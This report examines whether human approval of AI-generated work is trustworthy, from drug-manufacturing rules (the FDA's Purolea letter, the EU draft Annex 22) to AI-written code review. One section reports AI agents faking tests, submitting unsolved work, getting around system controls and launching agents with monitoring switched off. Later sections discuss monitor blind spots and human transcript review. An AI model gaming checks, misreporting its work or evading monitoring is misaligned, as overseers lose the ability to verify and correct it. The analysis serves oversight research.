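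Suppose the draft specification for our tablets allows 450 to 550 mg of paracetamol. Those limits look normal, and only a reviewer with the marketing authorisation at hand would see that they should be 475 to 525 mg.

This method would have helped Purolea only if somebody had listed which sources to collect. The firm had no validation report, and such a list would have made the gap obvious before the AI wrote anything. The list has to come from someone who knows the regulations, so the recommendation to use a consultant is probably the most useful part of the FDA's advice.

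### How thorough the review must be

The FDA told Purolea that its review must ensure the documents are accurate and "actually compliant with CGMP". This is a demanding standard for the documents, but the agency did not specify what the reviewer should compare them with, how long the review should take or what evidence of it the firm should keep. Somebody in the quality unit could skim a 40-page procedure in two minutes and approve it. If the procedure happened to be right, an inspector might never find out that it had barely been reviewed.

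The letter also doesn't specify who the authorised human should be. US rules separately require suitable education, training and experience, but in a very small firm the quality unit could be the owner, who would have the same gaps in knowledge as before when clearing documents. Read literally, the FDA's instruction covers a chatbot's answers as well as the documents it drafts. It can't cover a requirement the chatbot never mentions, because there is no output to clear.

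In the agency's defence, a warning letter addresses one firm's violations, so it is a poor place to set a general standard. A fixed depth of review would also suit some documents badly. BioPharm International proposes a lighter review for an internal training outline than for a master production record, which is sensible. However, the firm has to judge which documents are risky, and a firm that doesn't know about process validation is likely to judge badly.

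### What Europe's draft Annex 22 allows

The FDA applied an existing rule to AI-drafted documents, while European regulators have proposed restricting which kinds of AI a manufacturer may use. In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new annex to the GMP guide.

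In the six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, an application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model may be used for critical applications only if it has two properties:

- It is static, meaning that it does not go on learning from new data while in use.
- It is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

A camera system could qualify if it learned to recognise chipped tablets from photographs and the company then stopped it from learning further. Generative AI and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

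A company must test a permitted model on data that its developers did not use to build it. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the model's confidence in a result is very low, the company should consider having it output "undecided". Once the model is in use, the company must monitor its performance and check that the inputs still resemble the test data.

Three provisions cover human review. When generative AI is used in non-critical work, qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use. The other two provisions apply when a model advises a human operator and the company has therefore tested it less thoroughly. Under section 3.3, "the description of the intended use should include the responsibility of the operator", whose training and consistent performance "should be monitored like any other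 manual process". Under section 10.5, "records should be kept from this process". This may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model", depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

These two provisions are stricter than anything in the Purolea letter, because the company has to show that its reviewer performs consistently. Annex 16 does not require this even of a QP. But the provisions were written for static, deterministic models. For generative AI in non-critical work, companies "may" consider the principles of the annex that contains these provisions, where applicable. The reviewer requirements are therefore loosest for the models that are hardest to test, on the assumption that nothing important depends on those models.

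In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the arrangement as a trade in which the company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the person more. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many errors the person catches. Suppose a thoroughly tested model is wrong in 1% of cases and a less tested one in 5%. A reviewer has to catch 80% of the second model's errors to match the first model with no reviewer. For comparison, the radiologists who read mammograms in ordinary screening caught 70% of the cancers.

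Bhandari also gives an example of an error that a reviewer could hardly catch one case at a time. A client had built an AI tool that classified deviations by risk. Its quality team approved each classification, and each looked plausible. When the client compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never classified a deviation at one site as high risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model did not find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it rated deviations low or medium, including some that should have been rated high.

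The comparison worked because a long run of deviations with none at high risk is unlikely to occur by chance. If one deviation in five is normally high risk, the chance that a site has none among its first ten is about 11%, but the chance of none among 40 is about one in 7,500. A packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations, so somebody still has to read a few of them. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at a site the model was not trained on.

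It is unclear how the European draft would treat what Purolea did. A master production record directly affects product quality, which suggests that a language model should not write one. A company could reply that the model only produced a first version and that the person who approved it made the decision. That reply is not very convincing, because sections 3.3 and 10.5 imply that an application can be critical even when a person makes the final decision. On that reading, the European draft forbids something the FDA would allow with review.

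### Exclusion or a rule based on risk

The draft annex received about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* asked organisations to compile their members' comments and submit them together, so this is not the number of respondents. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that one of the main themes was opposition to outright bans on particular technologies. Industry associations want regulators to allow generative AI even in critical applications if the company has a robust way of controlling the risk.

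A consultant's article contains most of the case for exclusion, although its author does not think a ban is the answer. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies four controls in the annex that fit language models badly:

| What the draft annex asks for | Why a language model has trouble meeting it |
| --- | --- |
| Test data that nobody used in training | The company cannot inspect what an outside supplier trained the model on. |
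| A record of which features led to a decision | The model can produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. |
| A confidence score | The probability the model gives to its next word is not the probability that the statement is true. |
| Control over changes to the model | The supplier may change the model without the company noticing. |

Two of these problems look solvable. A company can test a model on unpublished deviation reports it wrote after the model's training ended, and the draft suggests collecting test data after training. The company can also download a model whose weights are available and run a fixed copy on its own computers. The other two problems are harder to solve. A reviewer who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

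Determinism is a weak criterion. A fixed copy of a language model, set to always pick its most likely next word, will usually give the same answer to the same question. That makes the model easier to test, but the answer can still be wrong. Drapeau adds that drug companies already control processes that vary, including biological tests and people.

The alternative is to regulate according to what happens if the model is wrong. Drapeau contrasts a model that finds and summarises old deviations for an investigator with one that determines the root cause. The model and the records could be the same, but an error in the second use does much more damage. This is the better principle, though its weakness is that the company assesses its own risks. An inspector can establish fairly quickly whether a factory uses a language model for a critical decision, but needs much longer to judge whether its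 risk assessment was any good. The firms that most need a clear prohibition are also probably the least able to write a good assessment.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with a public first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the event page, lists the questions for experts, including how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag a model's bad output) can stop invented data, and whether no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) allotted 55 minutes to human oversight and accountability, including questions. Speakers from industry and professional associations led all six topics, so the public session probably covered how to permit generative AI better than why to exclude it.

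Regulators may be moving towards the industry's position. In an interview for O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of GMP inspectors, said the drafters would decide whether the text could focus on a model's effect on patients and products instead of on whether the model is deterministic. In February, EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. As of December 2026, the exclusion is a published proposal that is not binding and may not be in the final annex.

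Either outcome would leave companies relying on human reviewers. Drapeau argues that companies should qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and repeat the assessment when any of these changes. In a practical test, the reviewer would have to spot errors such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. Drapeau's firm sells advice on this kind of qualification, but the proposal is a good one. Its limitation is that, like planting known defects among real items, it measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

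### Audit trails and electronic signatures

Alongside Annex 22, regulators put out for consultation draft revisions of Annex 11, on computer systems, and Chapter 4, on documentation. The Annex 11 draft drew even more comments, about 2,900, and as of April 2026 the drafting group had not yet reviewed them in detail.

The current Annex 11 (European Commission, 2011) requires companies to consider having an audit trail, based on a risk assessment, and to review it "regularly". The new draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, requires an audit trail in any system where users can change data, and the trail must be switched on and locked at all times. Someone not directly involved in the work must review the trail, normally before the company releases the batch. A company may review it later only if it can justify the risk of discovering an unwarranted change after release. Reviews that directly affect the release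 must be available to the QP at the time of release.

These rules would have applied to Ava's shared password and Shimoga's unreported injections. The draft directs reviewers to look for repeated activities, omissions and the reasons for changes. It also acknowledges that reading every entry may be ineffective, and encourages companies to target their reviews and use tools. This is close to review by exception, although the draft does not call for evidence of how many bad changes a targeted review catches.

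The draft rules on electronic signatures mostly establish who signed what:

- Signers must log in again to sign. For further signatures in immediate succession, a password or a biometric check such as a fingerprint is enough.
- The system records the time of each signature and, where applicable, asks what it means, for example whether the signer reviewed the document or approved it.
- If anyone changes a signed record, the system must either prevent the change or show the record as unsigned.

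The last rule would be valuable in a company whose AI agents can edit documents. If an agent changed one limit in an approved specification without telling anyone, the specification would lose its approval. Anyone who checked the recorded times could also see if a signer had approved 50 documents in a minute.

PIC/S's *Chapter 4* adds that a signature represents the signer's legally binding will and the signer must have the qualifications and authority for the task. A company may attribute an entry in a record to a computer system, but it must name the staff who are allowed to sign. An AI system could therefore write part of a batch record without being able to approve it.

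None of this shows that the signer read the document or would have recognised an omission. Purolea's owner could have logged in again, selected "approver" and left a traceable signature on procedures that omitted validation.

### AI help in reviewing batch records

No regulator appears to have said explicitly that a company may use AI to review batch records. PIC/S comes closest in its draft of Chapter 4, which refers to manufacturing decisions, such as batch release, that are "supported by" automatic scripts or artificial intelligence. Such systems must comply with the GMP rules, including Annex 11, and the company remains accountable for the integrity of any record that AI produces or processes. If a company continuously monitors a validated process, its automatic reports may consist of a compliance summary and a list of exceptions, but all the records must still be available to the QP.

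Together with Annex 22, this would probably allow a static, deterministic model that flags unusual entries for a person to examine. It would probably not allow using a language model to check the file and report to the QP whether anything is wrong, because release directly affects patients. In the United States, the FDA's letter to Purolea set conditions for using AI instead of forbidding it, which suggests that the agency would accept AI as an aid. But the letter concerns procedures and specifications, so it offers little support for letting AI review part of a batch record in the quality unit's place.

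Much of the useful checking would still be possible if language models were excluded, because it is simple comparison. Software without AI could have compared Shimoga's list of injections with the results in its batch record. A language model would be more useful for free text, such as an operator's note that the powder "looked a bit wet again", where "again" might point to an unreported deviation. A company could let the model flag such notes while a person continued to read the whole record. This would save no time, but a mistake by the model would do little harm unless the reader came to rely on the flags.

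A company that wants to save time has to show that the model misses no more than the people it replaces. PIC/S states that the company must therefore know how well the existing process performs. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate. Planting errors in copies of old batch records would provide that rate.

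## Whether approval of AI-generated artifacts meets the same conditions

A piece of work that an AI system produces and a person approves before use can be called an AI-generated artifact. Drug companies use AI to draft some documents and perhaps to help read batch records, and some software companies now use it to write most of their product. An engineer who approves that code or a manager who approves AI-written procedures is in roughly the QP's position, signing for far more than anyone has read and relying on tests and reports that came from elsewhere.

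Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Automatic tests run on the change, a colleague may review it, and somebody merges it. If the change causes trouble, the company can revert to the earlier version.

### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the batch-release model to this work has six premises:

1. The process that produces the artifacts is stable and validated.
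2. A written specification exists for each artifact.
3. The producer cannot alter the records that the signer relies on.
4. The signer is competent and free to refuse.
5. The signer has time for the exceptions.
6. The company can trace defects and recall the artifacts that have them.

If all six conditions hold, a person who has read only a few of the day's artifacts can truthfully certify the rest, much as a QP certifies a million tablets.

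Drug factories do not always meet these conditions either, and Shimoga failed the third. Approval can still be sound when a condition is poorly met, because good evidence of another kind can make up for the weakness. For example, a company that can test an artifact exhaustively needs to know less about how it was made.

### A process that never makes the same thing twice

Testing twenty tablets provides evidence about a batch of a million because the company intends them all to be the same. An AI model's output for one day, however, might include a corrected spelling, a new payment form and a script that deletes old accounts. A signer who reads the spelling correction learns nothing about the script.

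A random sample of AI-generated code changes can estimate their average defect rate even though the changes differ, just as it can for human programmers' work. If 299 randomly chosen changes contain no defects, fewer than about 1% of all the changes probably do. Supporters of applying batch-release sign-off to code can therefore argue that only the process has to be uniform. But an average is most useful when the defects do similar amounts of damage, and a 1% defect rate could mean a few misaligned buttons or a lost customer database. The company would have to sample the dangerous kinds of change separately, and it may not have enough of them for a useful sample.

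Validation also requires the process to stay the same. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Three major new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company's usage logs did not record which model a developer was using. The equivalent in a tablet factory would be getting three new presses in six months without noting in the batch record which one made the tablets.

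The model is also only one part of the process, so a company that has validated only the model has not validated the whole process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' accounts, and finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. For example, the agent may have had the wrong files or too many permissions.

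A new model version can be revalidated much faster than a tablet press. A company can keep a fixed version and, when it wants to switch, run the new one overnight on several hundred old tasks with known answers. But old tasks are a good guide only if the new ones resemble them. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, an analysis of AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that findings about a general-purpose model in one setting carry over poorly to the next, so each user has to gather its own evidence.

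One model's errors may also recur across many artifacts. Suppose a model omits the check on a user's permissions in one code change out of 200. A company that merges 10,000 of these changes has the same vulnerability in 50 places, and an attacker who finds one knows what to look for. Human programmers make careless mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one. But once somebody finds the fault, engineers can search for the other 49, as a drug company can trace every load that went through a faulty autoclave.

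Recurring errors are more worrying when a second AI system does the review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, warns that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A second check that misses the same errors adds no more assurance than the signatures that one manager at Pan forged for several colleagues.

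The first premise is therefore plausible for a narrow, repeated task on a fixed model version, such as updating the version numbers of third-party software, but it is currently mostly false for general programming.

### What a specification can settle

The specification for our tablets includes a range of 475 to 525 mg of paracetamol, but a request for code might only say "let customers change their delivery address". The requester surely also meant that customers should not be able to change each other's addresses, but an agent could meet the request as written and still allow that.

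Tests let a computer check part of the specification. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study that gave AI models programming tasks with automatic tests. Much of the code that passed was still unfit for use. The tests were presumably accurate about what they covered, but they left out other things a user needs.

Still, testing can do much more for software than for medicines, because it does not use up the product. A company can run a program on a million inputs and then sell it. If none of a million random inputs causes a failure, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is probably below three in a million. (Attackers do not choose their inputs at random, so the figure says little about security.)

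Some properties of a program can be proved. An engineer states the property as a theorem, such as "no input makes this program read outside its own memory". A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI well because invented reasoning does no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

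Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel. AI systems are reducing that work. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Succinct, a cryptography company, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to verify the mathematics behind one of its systems. The verification took only one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system, and it uncovered a real bug.

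A proof is stronger evidence than any sterility test, because it covers every permitted input rather than a sample. It also doesn't depend on the first premise, because if the checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote it was stable or validated.

But the signer has to check that the theorem states the right property. A proof about inputs up to a certain length does not cover longer ones, and a proof that a program never crashes does not rule out charging customers twice. At Succinct, a mistake in the trusted base, the part assumed to be correct, made a theorem weaker than intended. The team found most of its problems only after building a tool that made the theorems easier for people to audit. Proofs reduce the reading from thousands of lines of code to a few definitions, but someone competent must still read those definitions carefully.

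AI-written documents vary more. A master batch record must agree with the marketing authorisation, so a reviewer can check the limits one by one. Relins and Birks argue that investigation reports and analyses usually have no agreed standard of correctness. Such a document can mislead even when every sentence is true, because the writer left something out or gave it too little weight. The second premise holds for the drying time in a procedure but hardly at all for a report on why the dryer ran too long.

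### When the agent writes its own tests

In a drug factory, the quality unit is independent of production, but a coding agent often writes the code, its tests and the summary that a reviewer reads.

Suppose a shop wants a 10% discount on orders of €100 or more. The agent misreads this and gives the discount only on orders above €100. It then writes a test to check that an order of exactly €100 is charged full price. The test passes, and would fail if someone later corrected the mistake. The agent has not deceived anyone, but the test is no evidence that the code is correct, because both contain the same misunderstanding.

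*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists cases from the research literature in which AI systems left work incomplete, faked tests or got around system controls. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Jarmak reports a trial in which one model submitted work for every task but, according to an external check, solved only 44% of them. A signer who treated each submission as a success would have been wrong about the other 56%.

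The reply is that meeting this premise is an engineering problem, which software companies can solve more cheaply than laboratories can. They can run the tests on a machine that the agent cannot write to. Someone else can write the most important tests before the agent starts, and a person can review any edit to an existing test. Jarmak recommends tying each test result to the exact versions of the code, tests and environment used. These versions identify what was tested, as a batch number does for tablets. If the code fails and the agent corrects it, the corrected code counts as a new item and needs its own result.

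The signer can also repeat the tests. An importer that re-tests one batch in ten will often release several bad batches before finding the problem, but a software company can re-run every test on every change, paying only for the computing time. The third premise is therefore the easiest of the six to satisfy, though a company does not satisfy it if its agents administer the system that tests their work.

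For documents, the equivalent safeguard is to keep the source records where the agent can read but not edit them. This protects the evidence, but the signer still has to open the records.

### Who signs, and whether they can refuse

Contributors to the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system end each change with a "Signed-off-by" line and their name. The line stands for a statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the line because only humans can legally certify that statement.

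In that statement, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. The AI rules therefore also require the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. If nobody could build or test a fix, the submitter has to say so in the submission.

A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, addresses competence by requiring contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. They should also disclose which tools they used, what instructions they gave them and how they tested the result. The maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the kernel, may ask for an explanation, require more testing or reject the change. An earlier copy of the kernel rules also calls for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent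 and the model version, the detail missing from the logs that He and colleagues studied.

The Linux kernel's rules on AI code grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin, who promised to write them down, did not commit to enforcing them. A maintainer cannot see whether a contributor read the code, but can ask questions about it. A contributor who can't answer fails the rules' test.

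A kernel maintainer has much the same power as a QP, since no change goes in until they accept it. Employees may be less free to withhold approval. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured in merged changes per engineer. A reviewer who held up a colleague's change would have lowered the number management was watching.

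Keeping signers competent is also hard. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output. But Bara points out that companies adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, and checking its output takes those same skills, which decline without use. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

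The person who submits AI-assisted code often does not know the surrounding code well either. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, finds that 67.5% of AI-assisted changes came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most AI-assisted changes closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true of purely human changes. The contributors with little ownership may have been doing easier tasks, which would make the lighter scrutiny more reasonable, and the study recommends investigating this.

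Bodkin and colleagues propose testing competence directly through a comprehension audit, in which independent experts pick a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for up to about ninety minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what the team did and why. If they fail, everything that depends on the work stops until they have corrected the problem. Nobody in the industry can explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so the audit does not require this.

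The formula for sampling tablets also gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the method. Even so, it is better than another reminder to read carefully, because the company finds out whether its signers understand what they approve.

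### What people still read

The company in He and colleagues' study reached its target in ten months. Among the 564 of its 802 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. Not all of the increase came from the tools, since the study's main estimate is that adopting and using AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

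| Share of changes with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did more work than these percentages suggest. There were 3.1 times as many changes, so 21% is about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before. But the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes.

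The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, but this does not show that the missing review was unnecessary, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change. Developers often write a further change to fix the problem instead. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. A security hole that nobody has found leads to no reverts. Similarly, valsartan contained NDMA for up to four years, and a count of recalls during that time would not have revealed the contamination.

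He and colleagues treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that it misses defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with visible AI use and 46% for the rest. Multiplying the figures suggests that the total number of comments hardly changed while the amount of code nearly tripled, as one would expect if reviewers have a fixed number of hours. A person reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds a quarter.

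Pistillo and colleagues have compiled some of the figures that AI companies publish about their own agents. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (logs of what an agent did) a week. The company says this is one or two in every thousand, so its agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that its system escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding transcripts for human review.

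These numbers concern monitoring for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, and engineers may read the resulting code separately. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. A tiny share can still be an adequate sample, since a laboratory that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million examines one in 20,000. Fifty transcripts chosen at random each week would be reasonable evidence about common problems.

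But Anthropic's 50 are what remains after AI systems filter and summarise 100,000 flagged transcripts, so they are not a random sample, and people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Whether that is enough depends on how good the filter is. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in agents' transcripts, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review transcripts after the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. US airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

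Reviewers also have less time than in a drug factory. A suspicious batch of tablets stays in a warehouse during review, but agents do not always wait for approval. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

A company can therefore meet the fifth premise for code changes, which can wait in a queue, if it limits the queue to what its people can handle. It cannot meet the premise for actions that take effect at once. The premise is usually easier to meet for documents because there are fewer of them.

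### Undoing a bad change

A software company can often remove a bad change within minutes, but a patient cannot undo swallowing a tablet. The company's records also show exactly which lines the change affected and who approved it. This ability to trace and reverse mistakes is the best reason to accept a lower standard of review for code than for medicines. If a mistake would only break a search page for ten minutes, preventing every such mistake would cost more than it saves.

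The objection is that reverting the code does not undo what the code did. If it deleted records, leaked passwords or paid the wrong people, restoring the old version will not reverse the damage. Later changes may also depend on the bad one, so removing it after three months can break more than it repairs. For AI research, Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in the code can end up in a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can be corrected only by retraining. A drug company can withdraw a bad procedure too, but it still has to deal with every batch operators made under it.

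If a model version turns out to have a recurring fault, the company also needs a list of everything that version wrote, but that list may be incomplete. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of open-source changes by mid-2026, and they call this a minimum for actual use because many developers leave no trace of it.

The sixth premise therefore holds for a change that affects only display, provided the company records which model wrote it. For a change that moves money or destroys data, the reviewer should assume it cannot be recalled.

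### A release file for one day's changes

Suppose an online shop's agents produce 120 code changes in a day and one engineer has four hours to approve them. A file modelled on batch certification could look like this (all the figures are invented):

| The signer | Entry in the file |
| --- | --- |
| Certifies | Each of the 117 released changes answers a written request that a person approved. The required tests passed on the exact version released. No flagged item remains unexplained. Each change has a stated way to undo it. |
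| Relies on | A test system that agents cannot edit. A record of the model version, which the company has checked on this kind of task. A screen that flagged 58 of 60 planted defects last month. |
| Opens | All 14 flagged changes: nine that affect payments, permissions or the deletion of data, and five with something odd, such as an edited test. Six of the other 106, chosen at random. |
| Refuses | Three of the flagged changes: one whose agent altered a test's expected answer after the test failed, one that deletes old accounts with no tested way to restore them, and one that neither the signer nor any available colleague can explain. |

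Reading 20 changes at 12 minutes each takes the full four hours. The signer leaves 100 changes unread and does not claim to have read them. The signer also does not certify that the 117 are free of defects, just as a QP does not promise that each tablet contains 500 mg.

The signer reads the six random changes each day to test the screen. If the signer finds nothing wrong in 20 working days, the rate of noticeable defects among the unflagged changes is probably below 2.5%. Two or three bad changes a day could still get through. That is acceptable only if the screen catches the changes that could do serious harm, so the shop should plant more defects of that kind than of any other.

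If one of the six is defective, the signer should hold the other 100 until somebody knows why the screen missed it. That could delay a whole day's work, and managers will want to treat the defect as bad luck, so the company should decide in advance what to do, as importers do for unexpected re-test results.

The file also shows how a new model version would slow releases. The evidence about the old version stops applying on the day of the switch. Until the company has checked the new version, the signer has to open every change and so can release at most 20 a day. A company can avoid this slowdown by running its checks before switching.

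The file would be shorter for documents. If the agents had drafted three procedures, the signer would open all three and the approved sources they must agree with.

### Whether reading the work is worthwhile at all

Relins and Birks would not accept this file, at least for analytical work. They argue that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent because a police force cannot have both the time savings and real oversight. To find an error in an AI-written analysis, the reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out. That check repeats the work, so the AI saves no time, but without it the reviewer is approving something unchecked.

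The strength of this argument depends on the task. Checking is often much easier than producing. A person can confirm in minutes that a cited court case exists, and a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody on staff could have written. Running a program on known examples takes less effort than writing it. The argument is strongest for summaries. If an AI system reduces a 300-page investigation file to two pages and omits one failed test, the reviewer can find the omission only by going back to the file. The owner of Purolea could not have worked out the right answer at all.

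Relins and Birks also assume that the only way to check a piece of work is to examine its content. A QP relies on evidence about the process instead, and so avoids both of the options they describe, which for a QP would mean making the tablets again or approving them blindly. But this evidence is weakest for the work they have in mind. An open-ended analysis has no stable process behind it and no specification to test it against, so evidence about the process cannot replace the missing review. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these exist, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until evaluation methods exist for each kind of task.

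Other proposals would replace some of the reading with different safeguards. Kleppmann's proofs could do this for properties that somebody can state precisely. Naito would have institutions estimate the work each submission causes by counting things such as pages, claims and references, and admit only as much as their reviewers can handle. Anyone over the limit would have to wait. Nobody would judge the content at this stage, because an AI judge might make things up and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed figures, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review.

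Unlike the patent offices and courts that Naito has in mind, a company that runs its own agents can tell them to produce less. The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much output it would give up. At the end of the study, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before the target. If the company had still required people to review 89% of changes, the old share, it could have merged about 2.4 times as many as before, compared with the 3.1 times it actually merged. Keeping the old share of reviews with written comments would have allowed about 1.7 times as many. Under either limit, the company would still have produced far more than it did before AI, though the stricter one might have kept it from achieving the doubling that its management had promised.
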